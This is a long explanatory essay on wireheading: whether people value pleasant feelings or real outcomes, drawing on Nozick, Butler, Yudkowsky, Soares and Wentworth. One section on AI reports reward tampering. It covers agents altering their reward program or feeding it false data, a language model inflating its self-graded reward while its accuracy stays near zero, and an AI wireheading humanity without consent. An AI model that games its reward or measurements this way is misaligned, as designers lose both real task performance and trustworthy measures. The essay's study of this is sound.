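# Wireheading and what humans value: pleasant brain states or the outcomes they track

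## Wireheading and the two answers it is meant to separate

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly in the brain, without the events that normally cause it. A person usually feels good because of something that has happened, such as a meal, good news or a friend's visit. A wireheaded person would feel good because a current was running through an electrode. Philosophers and AI researchers use the idea to test whether people want good feelings or the things those feelings usually signal. A safe and permanent version of the electrode would give people what they want only in the first case.

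The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading*, a reference entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, also gives a wider meaning, which covers any method that maximises a good feeling directly while failing to bring about what people value. Cocaine, cigarettes and gambling are all examples. The wider meaning cannot be used to test what people value because, unlike the narrow one, it already assumes that they value something besides the feeling.

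### Where the word comes from

The idea of wireheading came from laboratory work by James Olds and Peter Milner, who reported in 1954 that rats would press a bar to send current into their own brains. Science fiction writers soon imagined people using such a device. The best-known case is Larry Niven's "The Organleggers", published in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) recounts how the detective Gil Hamilton finds his old friend Owen Jennison dead in an armchair, grinning. Jennison has starved over several weeks while a "droud", a cylinder in his skull, stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. In Niven's world people blame such addicts for their own fate, since nobody gets a droud without knowing what it does. But Hamilton suspects murder because he cannot believe his friend would have chosen this.

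Niven is often credited with coining "wirehead" in that story, but the date is doubtful. One reader in a forum thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, looked through the story and found only "current addiction"; the word itself turned up in Niven's "The Defenseless Dead" (1973). Another participant remembered it from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959). Both claims rest on little more than browsing and memory.

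### The same word in AI research

AI researchers use the word for a failure in machines. Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system, or "agent", tries actions, a program computes a number called the reward, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) separate the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent could raise its reward by pushing diamonds into the area, by altering the program that counts them, or by feeding that program false information about the grid. Everitt and colleagues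 call the last two methods reward tampering, and note that other writers call them wireheading. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the same failure as agents assigning themselves high reward "by fiat".

An AI can earn reward in ways its designers dislike without wireheading. *Defining AI wireheading* imagines an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. If it rewrites its internal reward counter, or builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air, it is clearly wireheading. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the designers will be just as unhappy, but the pressure really has gone up, so "wireheading" fits less well. Africa and Ting (2026) make a similar distinction in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They reserve "wireheading" for interference with the measurement and use "reward hacking"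 for the broader class, which includes exploiting a badly chosen measure. In their small example, a language model's grade for its own summaries served as its reward, which climbed to about 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, reward and accuracy both settled near 0.20.

In the newest work, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) shows that an agent can get stuck this way even when solving the task would yield more reward than abandoning it. He gave agents three artificial needs that build up over time, rewarded them for relieving those needs, and set them to fetch a key and get through a locked door. Some agents also had an action that reset the needs directly. These agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the action. Yet Metoyer calculated that on every layout he checked, some route that solved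 the task yielded more total reward than any amount of resetting without solving it. The failed agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they seem never to have discovered the task rather than to have become addicted to resetting.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the analogy with the rat precise for reinforcement learning agents, since in both cases the agent's own action raises its reward, and loose for systems that have no reward signal. The analogy is precise only about behaviour, because none of these definitions requires the machine to feel anything, whereas the question about human values depends on feeling.

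That question matters in practice to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want. The Alignment Forum entry warns that an AI with simple instructions to increase human happiness might wirehead everyone, possibly without their consent. The AI would be wrong about human values if people value outcomes for their own sake, but it might be right if they value outcomes only for the pleasant feelings they produce.

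### Pleasure, reward signals and desire

Pleasure is the agreeable quality of an experience, such as how good a warm bath feels after a cold walk. A reward signal, in a brain or an AI system, strengthens whatever led to it. A woman who finds a new message on her phone and then starts checking the phone more often has probably had such a signal, whether or not the message pleased her. A desire is a state that moves someone to bring something about, as thirst moves a man to get up and go to the tap.

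Reward and pleasure mostly go together in everyday life, and much writing on wireheading treats them as one thing. The Alignment Forum entry mentions some evidence that they are distinct, and that most proposed forms of wireheading would only make a person want to continue, without making them happy. The thought experiment therefore has to stipulate that the wire produces pleasure, because a wire that produced only a craving for more current would not test the value of feeling good.

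Something has instrumental value for people who want it only for what it brings. A bus ticket is an example, since a passenger who could ride home without one would not buy it. Something has intrinsic value for people who want it for its own sake, as a bather can want the warmth of a bath without any further purpose.

The two views differ on why people value things like a friend's recovery from an illness. On the outcome view, people want at least some things in the world for their own sake, whatever feelings result, and the friend's recovery may well be one of them. On the hedonist view, people ultimately want only pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience, so they value the recovery only as a means to that, even if nobody thinks of it that way. The distinction between means and ends also troubles people who design rewards for AI systems. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy,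 in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want as an end with what they want as a means.

### Two rules for choosing

Each view corresponds to a rule for picking an action. Under the outcome rule, a person picks the action with the best expected state of the world. She takes each state *w* that might follow an action *a*, multiplies its value by her present standards, V(*w*), by its probability, and adds up the results:

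choose the action with the highest Σ P(*w* | *a*) × V(*w*)

Under the feeling rule, she picks the action with the best expected feeling. The sum is the same except that F(*w*), the pleasure she herself would feel in that state minus the displeasure, replaces V(*w*):

choose the action with the highest Σ P(*w* | *a*) × F(*w*)

F covers the rest of her life, not just the next hour. A follower of the feeling rule could therefore easily refuse Jennison's droud, because a few weeks of bliss and then death by starvation would forfeit decades of ordinary pleasure. The two rules give different answers only if the user stays alive and well. The Alignment Forum entry meets this condition by describing a whole civilisation of wireheads whom robots feed and maintain.

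Tomasik (2014), in an essay on why animals and AIs might or might not wirehead, writes out what V could look like for a parent of two:

utility = 1 × own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

The outcomes in this formula are other people's feelings, which to the parent are facts about the world. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the parent's happiness is 5 and each child's is 6, for a total of 11. A wire would raise the parent to 9 but, through neglect, lower each child to 1. A parent following the feeling rule would accept the wire because 9 is more than 5, while a parent following Tomasik's formula would refuse it because the total would fall from 11 to 10. If the wire raised the parent to 12 instead, the total would be 13, and the parent following Tomasik's formula would also accept.

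That last result is typical of the mixed view, on which people want both good feelings and certain outcomes for their own sake, in varying proportions. Strictly, this is a form of the outcome view, but it deserves separate treatment because it makes a different prediction, that people will stop refusing once the pleasure on offer is large enough or the loss in the world is small enough.

Tomasik suggests, as a crude first account, that an agent wireheads if it scores an action by the standards it will have after acting, and avoids wireheading if it scores the action by the standards it has beforehand. A parent on the wire who believes the children are thriving will have no complaint, however they are actually doing. Tomasik's account explains why that contentment would not show that accepting the wire was right by the parent's earlier standards. But it does not explain the whole difference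 between the two rules, because someone whose present standard is simply to maximize their own pleasure can score the choice beforehand, with full information, and still accept.

### Four combinations of outcome and feeling

An outcome and the good feeling that normally goes with it can each occur without the other. Suppose a father's daughter falls ill abroad.

| | Good feeling present | Good feeling absent |
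|---|---|---|
| **Outcome present** | She recovers, he hears of it and is glad | She recovers, but he dies before the news arrives |
| **Outcome absent** | She does not recover, but a wire in his brain makes him feel as glad as if she had | She does not recover, and he grieves |

Most ordinary cases fall in the two cells where outcome and feeling match. Both rules rank those cells identically, with the glad father at the top and the grieving one at the bottom. When a father spends his savings on his daughter's treatment, an onlooker therefore learns very little about which rule he follows, because the treatment serves him whether he wants her to be well or wants to be spared the grief.

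The rules disagree about the other two cells. Wireheading provides the feeling without the outcome, while a benefit that a person never learns of is an outcome without the feeling. If only the daughter's health counts, the father who dies without learning that she is well has got what he wanted, and the wireheaded father has not. The feeling rule ranks the wireheaded father higher, and the mixed view can rank either father higher, depending on how much weight it gives to feeling and outcome.

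A forged letter from the hospital could also put someone in the bottom left cell, as could an experience machine, Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives a person any experiences they choose while they float in a tank. Wireheading is a simpler example because it supplies pleasure without requiring the person to believe anything about the world. That may also make it less tempting. Someone who wants only experiences could still refuse bare pleasure because they prefer a varied life with adventures in it. The top right cell is harder to reach by choice than it looks, since a father who arranges for his daughter's care after his death may enjoy some peace of mind while he arranges it.

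### Three questions that are easy to run together

"What do people value?" can mean at least three things. It can mean what moves people, which is a question for psychology. It can mean what is good for them. It can also mean what they would endorse on reflection, which Tomasik describes as what they would want if they knew more, had more experiences and had more time to think. The answers can differ, as when a smoker reaches for a cigarette that damages his lungs and wishes he did not want it.

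Hedonists have made claims of all three kinds. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* defends the position that pleasant experiences are intrinsically good, and painful ones intrinsically bad, by definition. That could be true even if people constantly chose other things over pleasure, in which case they would be choosing badly. And even if nothing except pleasure ever motivated anyone, it would not follow that pleasure is the only good. The example of the robot-tended civilisation tends to obscure the differences between these claims. The Alignment Forum entry notes that such a civilisation would be as happy as possible and would have no art, love or scientific discovery. A reader who recoils may mean that he would not choose it, that it would be bad for the people in it, or that he would reject it after thinking it over.

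The outcome view and the hedonist view, as defined above, are claims about what moves people and, in a more demanding version, about what they would endorse on reflection. What is good for people is a separate question. Claims about motivation and claims about endorsement need different evidence. Someone who keeps pressing a button that sends current into her brain shows what moves her at that moment. A refusal she would stand by after long thought, knowing exactly what the wire feels like, is evidence of what she endorses.

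## The case that people value what happens in the world

Ordinary behaviour fits the outcome view and the hedonist view equally well, so defenders of the outcome view argue mostly from cases in which someone gets only the outcome or only the feeling. In the most famous case, a person can have any experiences she likes, but the events she experiences do not happen.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she was actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. He asks whether she should plug in for life, having programmed her experiences in advance. He returns to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), and across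 the two versions he adds details that remove reasons a hedonist could also have for refusing.

| Reason for refusing | Detail that removes it |
|---|---|
| She might miss out on good experiences | She chooses from a large library based on other people's lives |
| Her tastes might change | In the 1974 version she leaves the tank briefly every two years to choose the next two |
| Knowing that it was fake would spoil it | Inside, she believes that everything is really happening |
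| A life without surprises would be dull | A random device can choose among options she has selected |
| Other people need her | They can plug in too |
| The operators might be untrustworthy | Friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines |
| Plugging in is frightening | The distress lasts a few moments, and the bliss lasts a lifetime |

The experience machine is a better test of whether people value what happens in the world than a wire that delivers only pleasure. Someone might refuse the wire to keep a varied life, but the machine can supply that too, so anyone who refuses the machine needs some other reason.

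Nozick gives three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the machine is brave, kind or witty. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines people to a reality no deeper than human beings can build, and many want to stay open to something deeper. He thinks this explains why people disagree so intensely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a route to that deeper reality. The first two reasons don't depend on whether a deeper reality exists.

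Nozick then imagines machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn someone into the sort of person she wants to be. Nozick is sure that nobody would use it and then enter the experience machine, so people must want something besides good experiences and a good character. A result machine would produce any result in the world that its user would have produced herself. If a doctor used it, her patients would recover just as if she had treated them. Nozick finds these machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them, and he suggests that what people want may be to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

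If Nozick is right about the result machine, the "states of the world" in the outcome rule have to include how things came about. Patients cured by the machine are as healthy as patients cured by a doctor, but the doctor may still prefer to have cured them herself.

### From refusing the machine to valuing the world

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If people wanted only pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience for its own sake, they would accept a machine that they expected to give them the best available balance of the two for life.
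2. People would refuse Nozick's machine, even though they expected it to do exactly that.
3. So pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience are not all that people want for its own sake.
4. Since the machine offers every kind of experience, what else they want must be something other than experience.

Critics mostly dispute the inference from "people would refuse" to "people value more than experience". A refusal supports that conclusion only if the second half of premise 2 is true and the person deciding expects the machine to work as described. Someone who imagines the tank breaking down, or who is simply attached to the life she knows, may refuse for reasons a hedonist can accept. Surveys can test the first half of premise 2, which is a prediction about what people would choose.

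Nozick asks readers who say they would plug in to the experience machine whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only because they hold a theory that nothing but experience matters. That is a fair request, but readers who refuse should also examine their reasons, since some may be put off by the electrodes rather than by losing contact with the world.

In 1989 Nozick also made a stronger claim, that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. Even if everyone refused to plug into the experience machine, that would not establish this claim, because refusals are evidence only of what people want, and the claim is about what is good for them.

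Nozick thinks pleasure matters. He accepts short visits to the machine, and he thinks people would trade happiness against other things at some rate. One of his examples compares lives with the same total happiness. Suppose happiness in one life goes 2, 4, 6, 8 over four equal periods, and in another goes 8, 6, 4, 2. Both add up to 20, but Nozick expects most people to prefer the rising life, even if its total were slightly lower. He concedes that they might choose differently if the falling life contained vastly more happiness, which brings him close to the mixed view. The example counts against the feeling rule, which only adds feelings up. It is weaker evidence against hedonism in general, because a hedonist could say that the order of the feelings matters as well as the sum.

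### Contact with reality

Being in the experience machine's tank may matter less than it seems to, since two friends who knowingly enter the same simulation and play chess there are really playing chess with each other. Nozick finds a machine that gives everyone the same illusion less objectionable than a solitary one, but still objectionable, because people want a world that is actual as well as shared.

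In a cleaner test, the person would be alone and mistaken even about the simulated world. Suppose a woman loves tracing her family's history, and the machine sends her forged parish registers that contradict each other and makes her overlook the contradictions. Each apparent discovery thrills her, but she has discovered nothing. She is missing nothing if she wanted only the thrill, but if she wanted to know who her great-grandmother was, she has been failing for years without noticing.

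The real archive should also be less pleasant for her than the forged one. If both offered exactly the same experiences, even someone almost sure that only experience counts should pick the real one, because they would lose nothing by it and might be wrong. Her choice is better evidence of what she values if she picks the real archive despite cold reading rooms and years without a find.

Some people would not. One person who wants the real archive for its own sake is enough to refute the claim that hedonism is true of everybody, and one person who cares only about the thrill would refute the same claim about the outcome view. Either view might still be true of most people.

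### A pill for the joy of discovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, describes an argument he had with the futurist Greg Stock in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Stock had predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the joy itself. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. Each man's attitude surprised the other.

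Yudkowsky's answer makes sense under the outcome rule but not under the feeling rule, since he concedes that the pill might well feel better than research. He judges the pill by his current standards, under which a future where he feels delight but discovers nothing is bad. That gives him a reason not to start taking the pill, because if it were as good as Stock claimed, he might never want to stop.

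A commenter on the essay doubted that the pill could work, because the person taking it would look for the accomplishment behind the feeling and find none. If so, a convincing pill would also have to supply a false belief in the accomplishment, as Nozick's machine does.

Stock could have pointed out that real discoveries do make scientists happy, and that people generally do what makes them happy. Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that happiness must be their only reason. If he gets a headache while writing a blog post, he may take an ibuprofen both for the relief itself and so that he can finish the post. For hedonism to be true, happiness would have to be the only consequence that counts in every decision, not just the most important one. Yudkowsky took this point from a paper by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, though he could not remember which.

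He does not think that outcomes matter without anyone to experience them. A screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room, where nobody ever sees them, has no value for him. Full value seems to him to require both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it. The strictest version of this idea would be a product:

value = discovery × joy

If value is joy multiplied by discovery, the pill is worthless at any strength, because it yields no discovery. If the two are added instead, as in Tomasik's formula for the parent of two, a strong enough pill would be worth more than a real discovery. Yudkowsky speaks only of "full" value, so he may allow that joy alone is worth something.

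### Butler on food and stones

In the eighteenth century the English bishop Joseph Butler was already attacking the idea that people must be aiming at pleasure because pleasure results from what they do. Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, argues that appetites aim at external things and not at the pleasure those things bring. People enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, he says, because they already have an appetite for food and none for stones. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reconstructs the argument in two steps:

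1. Some external things please people because the people already wanted them, and would not have pleased them otherwise.
2. Therefore people sometimes desire external things themselves, and not just the pleasure that comes from them.

"External" here means anything except one's own pleasure, so even sleep counts. The word "some" is needed because, as Tilley notes, a cool breeze can please a person who had not wanted one. A wire in the brain would be another exception, since it would please people without giving them anything they had wanted.

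Sober (1992) objects that the conclusion does not follow, because Butler's premises are about what people want and hedonism is about why they want it. Suppose a man wants a garden because his friends told him gardening is a joy. He plants one and enjoys it because he wanted it. His pleasure depends on an earlier desire, as Butler says, but that desire came from an expectation of pleasure, as hedonists say.

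The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap by arguing that nobody can expect pleasure from a thing before wanting it. Tilley replies that people do, for instance because someone they trust tells them they will enjoy it or because it resembles other things that have pleased them.

Butler has therefore not refuted the hedonist view. Tilley argues, however, that Butler's premise defeats a popular argument for it, which is that people normally feel pleasure when they get what they want, so pleasure was probably what they wanted all along. If getting what they want produces the pleasure, they will feel it whatever their reason for wanting the thing. A mother who wants her son to pass his exams for his sake will be pleased when he passes, and so will a mother who wants it only for the pleasure of feeling proud, so an onlooker can't tell from their pleasure which mother had which motive.

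A more radical hedonist could claim that every desire is a desire for pleasure, so that "I want a watch" is a loose way of saying "I want the pleasure that I connect with having a watch". Tilley concedes that Butler cannot refute this without assuming the point at issue. Butler answers that people would then have no words for the difference between a man who coolly calculates his own advantage and a man who runs "upon certain ruin" to help a friend or hurt an enemy. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay more or less grants this and suggests calling the final reason for any action "happiness" as a convention, like writing QED at the end of a proof. That convention would not help predict who would accept a wire.

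### Can a mind care about anything outside itself?

People know the world only through their senses and their brain's model of it, so it can seem that they can care only about the model. On this view, a father who wants his daughter to be well really wants to believe that she is well, because the belief is all he can ever have.

*The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) answers this objection with a story about a robot that always does whatever will lead to the most stamps in its inventory. It ignores dice and bottle caps unless it expects to trade them for stamps soon. Some philosophers then discover that the robot is only a program with a few sensors. They reason that the program has no access to the real inventory, so it must be trying to maximise a stamp counter in its own memory.

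Soares replies that the program has no special access to the counter either. The counter is a pattern in hardware, the stamps are objects in an inventory, and the robot's actions can affect both. The philosophers are picturing a little person inside the robot who controls everything in its head and nothing outside it. Without the little person, there is no reason to think the robot can aim at the counter but not the stamps.

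To aim at the stamps, the robot uses its sensors to build a model of its surroundings, including the number of stamps it has. It predicts how many stamps it would have after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. The prediction is inside the robot, but it is about stamps. An engineer could also build a robot that predicted the number in its counter after each action and chose the action with the highest number. Soares considers it a more complicated explanation of what the philosophers have seen to say that the robot works this second way, but he accepts that it is possible, and it can be tested.

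In the story, an experimenter finds a way to raise the counter without adding any stamps, and gives the robot a choice.

| Choice | Change in stamps | Change in counter |
|---|---|---|
| Take one stamp | +1 | +1 |
| Take no stamp and have the counter raised | 0 | +10 |

If an experimenter offers a robot either a stamp or an increase of ten in its stamp counter, the robot will take the stamp if it maximises stamps and the increase if it maximises the counter. The robot takes the stamp, even when the experimenter offers to raise the counter by an astronomically large number or set it to its maximum. Watching the robot in normal conditions could not have shown which it maximises, because there the counter rises only when stamps come in. The experiment also depends on the robot understanding the offer, since a robot that was trying to maximise its counter, but did not realise that the experimenter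 could change it, would take the stamp too. Likewise, offering people an experience machine tests what they value only if they believe it would work.

The philosophers in the story then decide that the robot's refusal to let anyone tamper with its counter must be worth more than ten stamps on an inner scale, which they call "stampyness". When the robot also refuses the maximum setting on that scale, they propose another counter, for "micro-stampyness", which registers an action's worth at the moment of choice, before anyone can interfere.

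The philosophers could reasonably guess that the robot was trying to raise another counter if they could say where it was or what would raise it, because the experimenter could then offer to raise that one. But if they define the new counter as whatever the chosen action raises, nothing the robot did could count against their guess. The guess also wouldn't explain the robot's choice, since "it took the stamp because taking the stamp scored highest" leaves out why taking the stamp scored highest. Soares's explanation is that the robot expected to end up with more stamps.

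A hedonist can claim that anyone who refuses to plug into the experience machine must get more pleasure from refusing. This could be a serious hypothesis. Perhaps the thought of plugging in fills a woman with dread, and she refuses in order to end the dread. An experimenter could test that by offering her a pill that would make her perfectly comfortable about plugging in. If she turns down the pill too, and the hedonist then says she must get some further pleasure from turning it down, he is assuming by definition that people choose whatever gives them more pleasure.

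The robot example shows only that a mind which works entirely from an internal model can still aim at things outside that model. Finding out whether human minds do this requires evidence about humans.

### The true value and the estimate

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, puts the same idea into mathematical form in *The Pointers Problem*. In place of a human being he considers an ideal reasoner, whose model of the world consists of variables and the causal links between them. She observes a few of these variables directly, such as the light that reaches her eyes. Most of them are latent, meaning that she has to infer them, as she infers trees, cars and other people's moods. Her utility, a number for how much she values a state of affairs, depends mostly on the latent variables. If *X* stands for all the variables and *u* for utility, her rule is:

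choose the action *a* with the highest E[*u*(*X*) | *a*]

This is the outcome rule in different notation, with E standing for the probability-weighted average. She does the averaging in her head because she does not know *X*, but *u* is a function of *X* itself, not of her beliefs about *X*. She therefore uses her estimate to pursue a good outcome rather than trying to raise the estimate itself.

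Wentworth gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. He may want that person to live out a happy life even if he never learns what happened. In an invented example, a woman's brother is missing. She assigns a utility of 10 to his being well and 0 to his not being well, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that he is well. She could send money to a charity that might help him, which would raise the chance to 60%, although she would never hear the result. Or she could visit a hypnotist who would leave her 99% sure that he is well.

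| Action | Expected utility, by her present beliefs | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Send money | 6 | 6 |
| Visit the hypnotist | 5 | 9.9 |

She will send the money if she wants her brother to be well, but visit the hypnotist if she wants her estimate of his well-being to be as high as possible. She has to rely on her beliefs in both cases, so that reliance does not determine which of the two she wants.

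Wentworth is concerned that AI systems might mistakenly serve a person's estimate of the world instead of what happens in it. He imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by asking her to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one of those worlds a genocide is taking place, but she does not notice it in the pictures, so she ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. If she marks down only the worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

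A person's utility can depend on things she never thinks about, such as the happiness of people she does not know exist. To make a choice, she only needs to work out how her actions would change her utility, not its total.

This account has difficulty with people who value things that do not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to think that they are, but there are no ghosts, so nothing in the world could satisfy or disappoint him. Wentworth concludes that talk of values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, because people's values are defined in terms of their own models of the world. In programming, a type error means applying an operation to the wrong kind of object. The pointers problem is the problem of finding what, if anything, in the real world corresponds to the variables in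 such a model. Wentworth thinks that it certainly cannot always be solved.

A hedonist might argue that if a man can care about ghosts that do not exist, perhaps he only ever cared about his idea of them. But suppose he leaves out food for his ancestors' ghosts every night, and then becomes convinced that there are no ghosts. If he wanted the ghosts to be happy, he will probably stop, but if he wanted only the comfort of the belief, he should look for a way to get it back. Some people might do that, and the hedonist would be right about them.

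The trouble is also less serious for most of what people care about. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because it could learn something about other trees by examining one. A sick daughter or a missing brother is at least as easy to recognise as a tree.

### Outcomes that nobody feels

An outcome may produce no feeling in the person who wanted it, as when a missing brother is well without his sister knowing, or a daughter recovers after her father has died. Bequests are a more common example. A widow who leaves her house to her niece will feel nothing when the niece moves in. She may get some peace of mind from signing the will, and a hedonist will say that she signs it for that. But a doctor might offer her a harmless drug that would make her certain she had signed a will when she had not. If only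 her feelings mattered, she should accept, because she would have the same peace of mind and could also sell the house and spend the money on herself. If the offer appals her even when she believes the drug would work, she probably wanted her niece to have the house.

People who sacrifice their lives have even less chance of enjoying a reward. Butler describes a man who runs to certain ruin for a friend. Such a man gives up all his future pleasures for a few moments of satisfaction at most. Butler considers him and a man who destroys himself to destroy an enemy equally disinterested, since neither is pursuing his own happiness. A person can therefore want an outcome for its own sake without being kind.

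Hedonists can say that a rescuer who dies saving someone acted too fast to weigh anything, or that he could not face a lifetime of guilt if he stood by. The guilt explanation would be hard to defend if he had planned his sacrifice for days and turned down a drug that would have removed the guilt. Real rescuers are never offered such a drug, so their deaths are weaker evidence against hedonism than they first appear.

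An outcome can also be bad even if nobody feels it. In 1989 Nozick described a man whose great satisfactions all depend on deceptions he will never detect. Critics and friends pretend to admire his art and snicker behind his back, his wife has secret affairs, and his children secretly detest him. By the feeling rule, nothing is wrong with this life, and it is better than an honest life with slightly less pleasure. Nozick thinks few people would wish it on their children. The man enjoys his marriage because he thinks his wife loves him, but he wants her to love him, not just to go on thinking she does. If he began to suspect her, he could take a pill to remove the suspicion, or he could try to find out the truth and risk being miserable. Choosing the truth would be hard to explain by the feeling rule, unless he expected to find out eventually anyway. Hedonists suspect that readers of Nozick's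 example also imagine the man finding out, even though Nozick has told them he never will.

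## The case that people value how life feels

Hedonists can answer Nozick's example of the deceived man in two ways. They can say that he never wanted his wife's love, only the happiness of believing in it. Or they can accept that he wants her love for its own sake, but insist that his life is going as well for him as it would if she loved him. Most philosophers who defend hedonism today defend it only as a claim about what benefits people, not about what people want.

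### Wanting pleasure and benefiting from it

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, distinguishes four claims that philosophers have called hedonism.

| Form | Claim |
|---|---|
| Psychological hedonism | Pleasure is the only thing people can desire or pursue |
| Moral hedonism | Pleasure is the only thing people ought to desire or pursue |
| Rational hedonism | Pleasure is the only thing people have reason to desire or pursue |
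| Value hedonism | Pleasure is the only thing that is good for a person in its own right |

Psychological hedonism is the view that people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure and the avoidance of pain. According to Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the English utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill both held this view. Mill also argued that only pleasure is good in itself, because only happiness is good in itself and happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain.

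Mill observed that people come to desire money "in and for itself", often more strongly than they desire to spend it. He said that such people want money as part of their happiness. But money is not a pleasant experience, so either Mill had stopped using "happiness" to mean pleasure, or he had described people who want something besides pleasure.

Value hedonism avoids this difficulty. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, defends hedonism only as a theory of well-being, and says it is consistent with people pursuing goals other than pleasure. Suppose a woman spends ten miserable years exposing a fraud because she wants justice done. Crisp can agree that she wanted justice for its own sake and that she was admirable. He would deny only that the justice itself made her life go better, apart from any enjoyment it gave her.

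Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek are even further from the feeling rule. They defend hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts everyone's pleasure equally. Singer used to think that a person's life goes well when her preferences are satisfied, but reading the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick changed his mind, according to Oxford University Press's *Is pleasure all that matters?* Such a utilitarian would refuse a wire that stopped her from relieving other people's pain. She follows the outcome rule, and the outcomes she cares about are feelings, mostly other people's.

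Value hedonism and the outcome view can therefore both be true. Value hedonism matters here mainly because of what people might endorse on reflection. Someone who became convinced that only feelings could make her life better for her might stop refusing the machine.

### What makes an experience a pleasure

Eating a good meal, taking a brisk walk and listening to music are all pleasant, but they do not seem to share a single sensation. In 2003 Crisp therefore proposed that a pleasure is any experience that a person wants, while she is having it, because of how it feels. She need not want it to continue, since someone can enjoy a whiff of perfume while knowing that a longer one would make her sick.

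If wanting an experience can make it good for someone, as this definition implies, then it is unclear why wanting a friendship can't make the friendship good for her. Crisp replies that a thing must be both wanted and an experience. He does not think this restriction is arbitrary, since hedonism begins from the intuition that only conscious experience can affect well-being. But this gives someone who lacks that intuition no reason to accept the restriction. In the published version of the paper, *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), Crisp returned to the older theory that enjoyment has a feeling tone of its own.

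Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, see problems with both definitions. They adopt neuroscientists' idea that the brain adds a "hedonic gloss" to certain sensations. If the gloss is one particular feeling, as sweetness is one particular taste, some people might not care for it, and it would be strange to tell them that it is the only thing good for them. If the gloss is whatever people want for how it feels, the definition again relies on desire. They admit that the problem needs more work.

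### Would anything matter if nobody felt it?

Much of hedonism's appeal comes from a question raised in the Oxford University Press piece: how could anything matter to us unless we enjoyed it or it caused us pain? Crisp tests this idea by comparing three lives. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave and kind, and enjoys it all. Q has spent her whole life in an experience machine that gives her an exact copy of P's experiences. R does everything P does, but out of duty, and feels neither enjoyment nor suffering.

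Value hedonism implies that P and Q are equally well off, and Crisp admits that most people will recoil from this. But he doubts that R's life has any value for R, whatever she has achieved. If achievement were good for people in its own right, her life should be going at least fairly well.

Philosophers have also discussed a more extreme case, a "zombie" that behaves exactly like a human but has no conscious experience. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* begins from the strong intuition that such a creature's life is never good or bad for it. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble bases his case for hedonism on the similar principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experience feels.

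These cases show at most that a good life requires feeling, not that feeling is enough. If value is discovery multiplied by joy, as in the strict version of Yudkowsky's idea, R's life scores zero because she has no joy, Q's scores zero because she has discovered nothing, and only P's scores well. Crisp anticipates this kind of reply and asks why, if appreciating something beautiful can add value alongside enjoyment, it cannot add value without enjoyment. But many things work only in combination, as fuel and oxygen do in a fire. Hedonism is also only one way to explain the intuition about the zombie. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* considers five explanations, along with the option of rejecting the intuition, and finds considerable drawbacks in all of them.

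Someone can believe that only experience benefits a person without being a hedonist. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, imagines looking forward to hearing a new orchestra with an unusual sound. He would be deeply disappointed to get the pleasure of the concert without the music, because most of what was good about the experience was the sound. A hedonist can answer that the disappointment is itself unpleasant and that the full pleasure of the concert would leave no room for it. That answer does not explain why someone choosing beforehand would prefer the concert with the music if both options promised equal pleasure.

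Besides, all of this concerns what benefits people. A widow can leave her house to her niece without thinking that she herself will benefit.

### Knowing pleasure from the inside

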